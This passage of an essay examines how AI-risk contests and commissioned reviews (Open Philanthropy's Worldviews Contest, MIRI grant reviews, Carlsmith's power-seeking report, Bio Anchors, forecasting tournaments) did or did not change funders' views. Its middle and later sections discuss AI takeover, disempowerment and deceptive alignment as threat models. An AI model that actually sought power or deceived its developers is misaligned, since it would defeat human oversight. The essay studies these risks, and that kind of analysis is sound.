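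- It could move the judge's central estimate, for example from 20% to 12%.
- It could change the shape of the judge's distribution. A judge might still give AGI a 20% chance by 2043, but move most of that chance from the late 2030s to the late 2020s, which would be a reason to spend money sooner.
- It could clarify a concept. Two judges might discover that they disagreed only because they meant different things by "loss of control".
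- It could identify a crux, a point that would settle much of a disagreement, and so show which research was worth paying for next.

Most of these effects would not have met the Future Fund's thresholds. But Open Philanthropy's approach made it much harder for outsiders to tell whether its contest had any effect. A judge's estimate could have dropped from 40% to 10% without changing the published range. Open Philanthropy had also promised to award all six prizes, so the payments aren't evidence that anybody's estimate moved. By paying $1.5 million, the Future Fund would have publicly admitted that its estimate had moved.

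*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) opened the competition in March, and the main dispute was over the choice of judges. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the winners of the 2022 criticism contest, asked for a broader panel. He argued that many social scientists would see such a contest as "primarily confirmatory", more likely to reinforce a group's views than to change them. Larks, a forum user, replied that outside judges might reward arguments that were no use to Open Philanthropy. Schukraft shared Thorstad's concern about groupthink and had considered outside judges, but decided they would struggle to represent Open Philanthropy's point of view.

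The three were partly arguing about different goals. Only the staff can report whether they changed their minds, but they aren't well placed to judge whether they should have. The Future Fund had planned for both questions by letting its staff decide and giving a second jury some power to correct them.

### The winners

The contest drew 135 submissions. Schukraft named the six winners that September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023). Five of them had addressed the second question, which disappointed Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay on the first.

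One $50,000 prize went to an argument about interest rates and one $25,000 prize to Alex Bates's work on averaging forecasts. The other four were:

- Quintin Pope ($50,000) argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI's abilities that leaves safety methods behind.
- David Wheaton ($37,500) put the default chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1%.
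- Zach Freitas-Groff ($37,500) used classes of comparable cases to set starting probabilities for an AI takeover or catastrophe.
- Michael Cohen ($25,000) argued that AI systems trained to imitate people probably don't threaten humanity's existence.

Max H, a forum user, objected to Pope's essay in the comments on the results, arguing that the sharp left turn concerns AI at least as capable as a person, which current training methods hadn't come close to producing. Pope answered that he had considered sudden gains at that level and had argued that people could manage them. Max H replied that even a small, gradual improvement could be enough at that level, because such an AI could reflect on its own training methods and deceive people.

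Few of these arguments have had a real test since. The estimates of catastrophe assume that AGI exists, so if it hadn't arrived by 2026, someone who put the risk at 2% and someone who put it at 30% would both have expected to reach that year safely. Cohen's conclusion may still be correct, but it covers less of what developers do now that they also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results rather than for copying people.

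### The interest-rate argument

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish started from the reasons people save. Someone who expects to be dead next year has no use for savings, and someone who expects to be very rich has little. If many people expect either, they lend less, and interest rates rise. Economists often summarize this as

$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), $\rho$ is how much people discount the future, partly because they might not be alive, $g$ is economic growth, and $\sigma$ is how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. If $\rho$ is 1% and $\sigma$ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Dangerous AI would raise $\rho$ and beneficial AI would raise $g$, so the prospect of either should push rates up.

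But at the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government debt was only 1.6%. The three economists built a model using a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which implied a 45% chance by 2043 of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did. They took the 15% chance of catastrophe from the Future Fund. In the model, the 30-year rate was 5.9% if people held these beliefs and 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI.

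They concluded that either transformative AI is further away than many people in AI safety believe, or investors are making an enormous mistake. They argued that anyone who believes investors are wrong should borrow now or bet that interest rates will rise. They estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone.

The argument is most effective against very short timelines. In the model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 adds 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, which would be hard to miss. Beckstead's forecast of a 20% chance by 2043 adds only 1.1 points. With no AI at all, the model's rate was already 1.2 points above the real figure. Chow and colleagues reasonably attributed this gap to the model's simplicity and asked readers to look at the differences between its results. But inferring what investors believed in 2022 requires knowing what the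 rate would have been if they had not expected transformative AI, and an error of 1.2 points is large enough to hide the entire effect of the Future Fund's forecast. The argument is also almost no help with the contest's second question, because raising the chance of catastrophe from 0% to 100% moves the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

Many critics replied that the market was wrong, because few investors had thought about AGI. Someone who spots the mistake may also be unable to profit from it, since winnings would be useless if AI killed everyone and would matter little if it made everyone very rich. As Chow and colleagues had already pointed out, a trader could take profits as soon as other investors noticed the mistake, unless AI arrived very suddenly. But the trader might lose money for years while waiting.

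These replies accept the essay's two options and choose the second. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the results, instead disputed the link between AI and interest rates. He suggested that the prospect of living longer, or the fear of missing out on extreme wealth, could lead people to invest more, which would lower rates. If he is right, rates could be low even if investors fully expect transformative AI.

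Later evidence favors Barnett. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US government bonds around major model releases, and its July 2026 version covered 30 release dates up to December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mainly around releases when forecasters on the site Metaculus moved their predicted date for AGI earlier. An investor who followed the essay's advice around those releases would, on average, have lost money.

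In a simple model like the essay's, with $\sigma$ set to 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.098 points. Either would be an odd response to news that AI is improving faster than expected, so Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI may enrich people who own shares and leave the buyers of safe bonds expecting less, the winners may save most of what they gain, or growth may make the US government a safer borrower. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the finance researchers Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions whether falling yields mean that investors have become gloomier about growth.

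*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up, found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to Andrews and Farboodi. One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

The prizewinning inference is therefore weaker than it looked in 2023. If news of faster AI progress can lower interest rates, low rates don't show that investors dismiss the possibility. The new evidence is limited, because 30 dates is a small sample and other events move bond prices. Investors in 2022 may well have been ignoring AGI, as Barnett believed, but he based this mostly on how rarely they talked about explosive growth.

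A related argument, based on business investment, has held up less well. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which didn't win, covered asset prices as well as interest rates. Sanders argued that a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion to a company, and that nobody was investing close to that much. Andrews and Farboodi cite research from 2026 that interprets the AI spending of large US technology companies as a sign that they expect high but very uncertain economic growth.

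### Bates and the averaging dispute

When Alex Bates won $25,000 in the 2022 criticism contest, the judges told him that he hadn't shown why careful uncertainty analysis mattered in fields where less is measured than in global health. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* tries to show why it does. The essay is therefore a small effect of the earlier contest, though on a critic instead of an institution.

Beckstead had said he would probably change his mind if somebody persuaded him to revise the numbers in an analysis by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had broken AI catastrophe into a sequence of six steps that all have to happen. Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each step, given the ones before it. Their average answers multiply to 18.7%, not far from Beckstead's 15%.

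Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. To make each one, he chose a respondent at random separately for each of the six questions, took that person's answer, and multiplied the six answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Low answers have an outsized effect because a single answer of 10% divides the total by ten, and no other answer can exceed 100% to make up for it.

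To summarize the artificial forecasts, Bates used the geometric mean of odds and got 1.6%. Much of the subsequent argument was about this choice. Suppose three forecasts of a catastrophe are 1%, 10% and 50%. Their ordinary, or arithmetic, mean is about 20%. To find the geometric mean of odds, convert each forecast to odds, multiply the three together and take the cube root:

$$\sqrt[3]{\frac{1}{99} \times \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{1}} \approx 0.104$$

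Odds of 0.104 to 1 are a probability of about 9%, less than half the arithmetic mean.

The right average depends on where the three numbers came from. If they are the opinions of three equally informed people, there is a good case for the geometric mean. Jaime Sevilla, a forum user who defended it, said that it had the best record on complex events and that the arithmetic mean gives one alarmed person too much influence. If one forecaster in ten says 50%, the arithmetic mean can't fall below 5%, however low the other nine estimates are.

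If the numbers instead describe one person's uncertainty about the world, the arithmetic mean is correct. Imagine three urns in which 1%, 10% and 50% of the balls are red. Someone who picks an urn at random and then draws a ball will get a red one about 20% of the time. Anyone who offers bets on red at odds that imply a 9% chance will lose money on average.

The Future Fund had defined its probabilities as fair betting odds, which favors the arithmetic mean. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, gave the arithmetic mean of Bates's results as 9.7%. Mixing independent answers shouldn't by itself lower this mean below 18.7%, so some other feature of the model presumably explains the difference. If Beckstead had adopted 9.7% as his own estimate, it would have been too high to meet the 7% threshold, but adopting 1.6% would have qualified Bates for $1.5 million.

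Bates thought readers should pay less attention to any average and more to the distribution of risk. Sevilla's other objection is more serious because it applies to the distribution too. Bates drew each answer from a random respondent, which treated the six stages as independent, although someone who is pessimistic about one stage is likely to be pessimistic about the next.

A pessimist might answer 90% to all six questions and an optimist 40%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 53% and 0.4%, which average about 27%. Mixing their answers at random produces 64 equally likely combinations, which average only 7.5%. Just one of the 64 gives the pessimist's 53%, though half of the sample holds that view. The geometric mean of odds falls much less, from about 6% to 5%. Correcting this error might therefore change Bates's 1.6% only modestly, but it could greatly change his picture of very dangerous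 outcomes.

Sevilla would have combined each respondent's overall estimate instead. When Bates asked his respondents directly for that estimate, their answers averaged 23.2%. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) raised a related problem with another model that divides AI risk into layers. He argued that the relationships between the layers can make disaster more likely than it first appears.

One of Bates's recommendations makes sense whichever average is right. He advised funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, particularly whether people could contain a misaligned AI. If informed people disagree as much as his respondents did, resolving some of that disagreement could be more useful than refining the average.

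### What the judges said

Chris Leong asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft replied that Open Philanthropy's staff held a range of opinions, and that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as collectively moving the judges' views "a ton". He added that the winners were more skeptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was, since it had asked for the best challenges to its worldview.

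His answer rules out a dramatic change but not a modest one. A judge who went from 20% to 15% could truthfully have given it, and a change of that size might still matter to a large funder. Another forum user, ShayBenMoshe, then asked whether and how any entry had informed a judge in one of the ways listed in the rules, adding that it would also be valuable to know if none had. Nobody from Open Philanthropy answered in the thread.

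Schukraft wrote in the announcement that the judges found some of the arguments in the winning essays much more convincing than others, and that they sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. He didn't say which arguments these were. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay, complained that readers therefore couldn't tell what the judges had learned, and that most of the effort by authors and judges would be wasted. He hadn't thought to enter his rebuttal, and regretted it once he saw what had won.

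In the same announcement, Open Philanthropy awarded a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament held outside the contest. It described the tournament's results as the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

The judges read the six winning essays closely, and some beliefs probably shifted a little, but Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a revised probability or credited any of the essays with a change in its AI grants. Anonymous estimates from each judge, made before and after reading the finalists, would have largely shown whether the essays changed their minds. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists the $225,000 in prize money as a grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

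## Commissioned reviews of AI risk research

Open Philanthropy never published how much the contest essays changed its judges' views, but it has been more open about some of the reviews it commissioned. In 2016 it asked academics and its own advisers to assess a research institute it was considering funding. Later it had about a dozen people, and then a group of superforecasters, review a report by its own analyst Joe Carlsmith. Readers can compare the reviewers' conclusions with what the funder did next.

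### MIRI's five papers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It was among the first groups to write at length about how to make an AI's goals match human values. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to mathematics. Its main program, Agent Foundations, studied questions such as how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. Few people outside MIRI worked on these questions, so funders struggled to tell whether the work was good.

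Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five recent papers or results it considered especially noteworthy. It wanted mostly work by newer staff, partly to learn what further hires might add. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its four technical advisers, might have helped write. The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Two advisers reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, though its breakdown by paper lists only seven outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

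Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy said its advisers saw all five results as comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The outside reviewer of one paper was more impressed and thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it.

The advisers also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years. This criticism was the more damaging one, and it came from Open Philanthropy's own advisers rather than the academics, who were commissioned only to help judge how much progress MIRI had made. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's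 relevance particularly tentative, and some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable.

Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of the three finished papers without the reviewers' names, and three of the four advisers let it publish anonymized versions of theirs. It didn't publish the reviews of an unfinished draft, which had divided reviewers the most. The grant page also left out the detailed reasoning behind the verdict on relevance, though it promised to add this later. Readers therefore had much more evidence about the quality of the mathematics than about its relevance. They also can't check whether the anonymous academics had ties to MIRI or to the funder.

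### A prediction that protected MIRI

MIRI had predicted in writing that, whether or not the work was good, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. This was honest, but it also meant that a bad review would be little evidence about the quality of MIRI's work.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer has an 80% chance of being unimpressed if the research is excellent and a 90% chance if it is poor. A funder who starts out 50% confident that the research is excellent should be about 47% confident after one unimpressed review. An enthusiastic review, which is rarer, would raise that confidence to 67%. However, any organization with unusual ideas could predict that reviewers will probably be unimpressed even if its research is excellent, so a funder needs a reason to believe the prediction. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative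 to the reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

### From $500,000 to $3.75 million

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The top figure, for two years, would have paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy declined to give that much, mainly because of its doubts about the research, and settled on $500,000 for one year. It made the grant in August 2016 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2016). MIRI (2016) told its supporters that this was still the largest grant it had received.

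Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI some money, partly because it had doubts about the assessment, wanted more researchers in the field, and credited MIRI's early work on AI's values. Part of the money was a "participation grant", because MIRI's senior staff had spent so much time on the review. Nick Beckstead, who later announced the Future Fund's AI competition, made the decision with Dewey and Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy regarded MIRI as part of the effective altruism community and particularly close to its own values.

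The review appears to have reached rung four of the ladder by reducing a grant, but the reduction didn't last. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, five-sixths of the annual sum it had declined to give. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) said the money would have a major effect on MIRI's plans. If Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given the full $3 million over two years, the review cost MIRI about $1.25 million over those two years.

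Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) lists one favorable review as the first reason for increasing MIRI's grant. A machine learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy didn't name the researcher, but said the machine learning community generally regarded this person as outstanding and at least one close adviser agreed. It had not previously found anyone as well qualified who was as excited about MIRI's research. The other main reason was that Open Philanthropy had now made more grants in the area, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

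The obvious complaint is that one enthusiast outweighed many skeptics. A funder that keeps looking for a favorable expert will probably find one. With the invented numbers above, at least one of ten reviewers would be impressed 65% of the time if the research is poor and 89% of the time if it is excellent. Someone who learns only that at least one was impressed should raise their probability that the research is excellent from 50% to about 58%, not 67%.

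Open Philanthropy has two good replies. First, the new review covered logical induction, which MIRI thought better than its earlier papers. It was the one result that no outsider had reviewed in 2016, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Second, Open Philanthropy claimed only that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, not that it was probably valuable, and admitted that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it skeptical. For that claim, one excellent judge who sees something special may matter more than the average opinion.

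Even so, the 2016 assessment gradually stopped limiting the grants. Open Philanthropy had written that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. In 2019, it added $2,652,500 over two years, although the committee deciding on the grant saw its pros and cons much as earlier write-ups had described them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

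The second set of reviews concerned a forecast instead of a grantee. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) gives the basic argument in four steps: some AI systems become capable enough to threaten humanity, some of these develop goals that conflict with human ones, they seek power to achieve those goals, and people permanently lose control of their future. Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, divided a version of this argument into the six premises that Alex Bates later used in his prizewinning essay. Each one assumes that the earlier ones are true:

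1. **Timelines.** By 2070, developers can affordably build AI that beats people at important work, makes plans, and understands how power would help it carry them out.
2. **Incentives.** People have strong reasons to build and use such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look worth using.
4. **High-impact failures.** Some of the flawed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
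5. **Disempowerment.** The problem grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe.** Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe.

Here are Carlsmith's numbers next to those of two reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, and the superforecasters' medians.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
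| Timelines | 65% | 25% | 77% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.5% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 0.5% | 65% | 1% |

Small disagreements about each premise grow quickly when forecasters multiply six probabilities. An optimist who put every premise 10 percentage points below Carlsmith's estimate would calculate a risk of 1.6%, while a pessimist who went 10 points above him on each, stopping at 100% for the last, would get 12.7%, nearly eight times as high.

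Aschenbrenner is a real example. He agreed with Carlsmith exactly on three of the six premises. On timelines Carlsmith's number was 2.6 times his, on disempowerment it was twice his, and on catastrophe 1.9 times. Together these account for a tenfold difference in the final risk:

$$2.6 \times 2 \times 1.9 \approx 10$$

Readers can therefore see where two people disagree, which a bare "5%" and "0.5%" would not show. But the format may push estimates down. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time of the 2016 review, argued that people often forget to assume that the earlier premises are true, and are too reluctant to give a premise a probability near 100%. He also thought that survival, not catastrophe, needed many things to go right. Six conditions for survival, each with an 80% chance, would give only a 26% chance of surviving, so multiplication can make either conclusion look unlikely. Kokotajlo's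 overall estimate was about 1.5 times the product of his six answers, which fits Soares's worry.

### The first reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked for the reviews and eventually published twelve, two of them anonymous, with Carlsmith's replies to some of their points. An academic economist also wrote one but didn't want it published in that format. Reviewers who disagreed with Carlsmith could therefore publish their full arguments, and a public spreadsheet listed their numbers beside his.

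The choice of reviewers was less independent than the publication of their reviews. At least five of the ten named reviewers worked in or close to the movement around that time, including Soares; Ben Garfinkel, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad, who worked at Oxford institutes with close ties to it; and Aschenbrenner, who joined the Future Fund. The estimates still ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). The median of the twelve was about 3% and the arithmetic mean about 17%, so a reader could use the same reviews to argue that Carlsmith was too worried or not worried enough.

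Thorstad's estimate differed from Carlsmith's largely because of two answers. He put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%, while Carlsmith had put both at 40%. Those two differences alone lower the risk estimate by a factor of 32,000. Among other things, Thorstad wanted a better positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. Garfinkel was skeptical of that claim as Carlsmith had stated it, and thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power.

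David Wallace questioned whether the first and third premises could both be true, as the report's argument required. He suspected that nobody would learn how to build such capable systems without also learning a good deal about their motives. If he was right, progress on capability would also bring progress on safety.

Another recurring disagreement was about warning shots, meaning smaller failures that alert people in time to prevent a larger one. An anonymous engineer put the chance that safe systems would be hard to build at 80%, but the chance of high-impact failures at only 10%, expecting people to learn from earlier mistakes. Soares expected few useful warnings and an incompetent response to any that came. Evidence about how companies and governments respond to AI accidents could therefore change both their views, even if better arguments about the goals of future machines changed neither.

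Carlsmith raised his own estimate from 5% to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. This moved him further from most of his reviewers, since seven of the first ten reviews that Open Philanthropy published had given estimates below 5%. The more pessimistic reviewers may have persuaded him that using six premises made the risk look too small, or he may have been reacting to progress in AI. Because his reason is unclear, the increase can't be attributed to the reviews.

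### The superforecasters

The next group of reviewers had fewer ties to the subject. The Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters to complete nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers. They first answered alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and gave final forecasts in May 2023.

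The superforecasters' headline figure of 1% was lower than Carlsmith's almost entirely because of what they expected to happen after dangerous AI systems existed. Their first three medians, in the last column of the table, multiply to about 42%, twice his figure. They thought it more likely than he did that people would have strong reasons to use AI systems that were very hard to make safe. But their last three medians multiply to 0.5%, compared with about 25% for his.

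Their median for the whole argument was also about five times the product of their medians for the individual questions. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person, but it may be a sign of the problem Soares described.

In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith said that he had moved somewhat toward the superforecasters' estimates, but he gave no new number. Most of their written arguments hadn't changed his mind, and he was unsure how far to trust their track record as a guide to questions about the distant future. He was even less inclined to defer on the last premise, which he saw as mostly a question of ethics. That premise explains little of the gap between his overall estimate and theirs, since replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their medians only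 from 0.2% to 0.5%.

He also said that he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. This can be a legitimate reason for a small update. Suppose he started at 10%, thought there was a 20% chance that the superforecasters would be as worried as he was or more, and would have gone up to 14% if they were. To be consistent, he should go down to 9% if they turn out less worried:

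$$0.2 \times 14\% + 0.8 \times 9\% = 10\%$$

The more confidently Carlsmith expected the reviewers to disagree, the less their disagreement should change his view. But he admitted that he hadn't written down a forecast of their answers beforehand, so neither he nor his readers can check how much disagreement he had already allowed for. The same problem lets an institution avoid changing much by always saying it expected the criticism.

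Carlsmith raised a stronger objection to his own view. He thought much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give considerations that everyone already knew, and that good forecasters might be best at this kind of weighing. If so, their skill would show in their numerical estimates rather than in their written arguments, which he had found unpersuasive.

The project did change a stated belief, which is rung two. Carlsmith wrote that he had become somewhat more skeptical of his own reasoning, partly because of the superforecasters and partly because of other outside evidence, including that investors and academic economists didn't seem to expect explosive growth. He didn't mention the prizewinning essay that had made the argument about markets.

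Decisions that followed from either round are harder to find. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have changed a grant or its spending on AI because of them. The superforecasters put the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%, if AGI arrived by 2070. The Future Fund had at least announced a prize in advance, offering $500,000 to anyone who could bring its own estimate on almost the same question down to 7%.

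### Cotra's forecast and Lin's objections

Carlsmith's first premise depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate this in 2020. She compared the computation that developers could use to train an AI with the amount they might need. She based her guesses about the amount needed on several biological "anchors", such as the computing power of a human brain. The most extreme anchor was the total computation in all animal brains throughout evolution.

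If training a transformative system takes $R$ times as much computation as the best model of 2020 used, and effective computation multiplies by $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\log R}{\log g}$$

Effective computation includes gains from faster chips, more chips, and algorithms that get more out of each chip. If it grows 3.6 times a year, closing a trillionfold gap takes about 22 years. Cotra's full model was more complicated and put the median date at around 2050.

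Jennifer Lin reviewed the forecast in April 2022 and later won $20,000 for the review in the criticism contest. Unlike the other two reviews, hers may not have been commissioned. It isn't clear who, if anyone, asked for it, or whether Lin had earlier ties to Open Philanthropy. Her post introducing the review, *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, includes the contest judges' summary of her two main objections.

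The first was that the designs of 2022 might never become AGI, however much computation developers gave them. Cotra had estimated about an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work. Lowering this to 50%, and assuming that AGI couldn't arrive by 2050 any other way, would reduce a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 to about 31%. Lin didn't give a figure for the delay herself.

The second objection concerned the evolutionary anchor, which was supposed to give an upper limit on the computation needed to develop AGI. The argument was that if developers found nothing better, they could in principle search for an intelligent design as evolution had, using no more computation than evolution did. Lin replied that nobody knows how to specify the set of designs to search. It has to be large enough to include one that could become AGI, but small enough for the search to finish. Without such a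 set, the amount of computation that evolution used isn't an upper limit.

One reader called the critique important and well written but disagreed with it. The reader thought Lin considered this possibility about 50% likely and Cotra about 10%. The reader found even 5% generous and attributed the dispute to different intuitions. That explanation is probably fair for 2022, since no experiment available then could have shown what much larger models would do.

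### What revised the forecast

That August, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI ten years closer (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Lin's review can't explain this change, because accepting either of its objections would have moved the date further away. Cotra's reasons included fast progress on some benchmarks, the continued success of larger models, and conversations with colleagues. She also lowered her threshold for transformative AI. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough to transform the world, because the automated researchers could quickly build the rest.

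Later revisions also moved the forecast earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model allowed for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The analyst John Crox then compared the model's inputs with data from the research group Epoch and found that effective computation had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, rather than the 3.6 the model assumed. In the simple formula above, this cuts the wait from about 22 years to 12. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's full model gave a date of 2030.

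Most of the error came from one input, the yearly gain in training efficiency from better algorithms. Cotra had assumed about 30%, but the real figure was about 200%. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Correcting this input alone shortens the wait in the simple formula to about 13 years.

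Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted this briefly while arguing that the whole forecast depended on chips continuing to get cheaper. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, though he had two more years of data. A week spent checking this one growth rate would have improved the forecast more than challenging its central assumptions, which the contest judges had praised Lin for doing.

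Lin's objections have held up less well than that input, though they haven't been refuted. AI has kept improving as developers add computation, which counts against her first objection, but she could still be right that something essential is missing for AGI. Her second objection now matters little in practice, since nobody has needed to imitate evolution to make progress.

Neither Lin's review nor Cotra's own revision seems to have changed what Open Philanthropy funded. Cotra thought her shorter forecast should in theory mean spending more on AI risk relative to other causes. But she explained that Open Philanthropy had already wanted to spend more on AI risk, and was limited more by a shortage of people to find and assess grants than by a shortage of money.

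## Forecasting studies that paid skeptics to debate AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, had people who disagreed about AI risk debate each other and measured how much their views changed. Carlsmith's reviewers, by contrast, were responding to a report he had already finished. The institute ran a large tournament with cash prizes in 2022 and a smaller study in 2023. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, co-authored the reports on both.

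### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Clancy (2023) describes how it worked in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate. Finally, everyone saw what the other groups had predicted and why. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

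Forecasting contests normally pay people for accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades. The institute promised accuracy prizes for questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored higher the closer they came. It also paid bonuses to participants who scored well on these predictions and wrote persuasive explanations.

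The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar reported these median forecasts for AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
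| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to change this. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the payments for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the journal version of the results, also found that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

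Several participants offered explanations in the comments on the announcement. One had waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details. This participant also found it hard to read the notes from about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Another had often changed their mind in conversation, but doubted they had ever done so in a comment thread. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. The tournament was therefore a poor test of whether argument can settle the question, though it probably resembled how people usually argue about AI risk online.

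The choice of experts may also have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed might be unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. The superforecasters' skepticism was useful to a funder within the movement partly because they were more distant from it.

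Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. This is weak evidence that better forecasters were less worried, because the expert figure comes from only five people. The superforecasters' higher scores also came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

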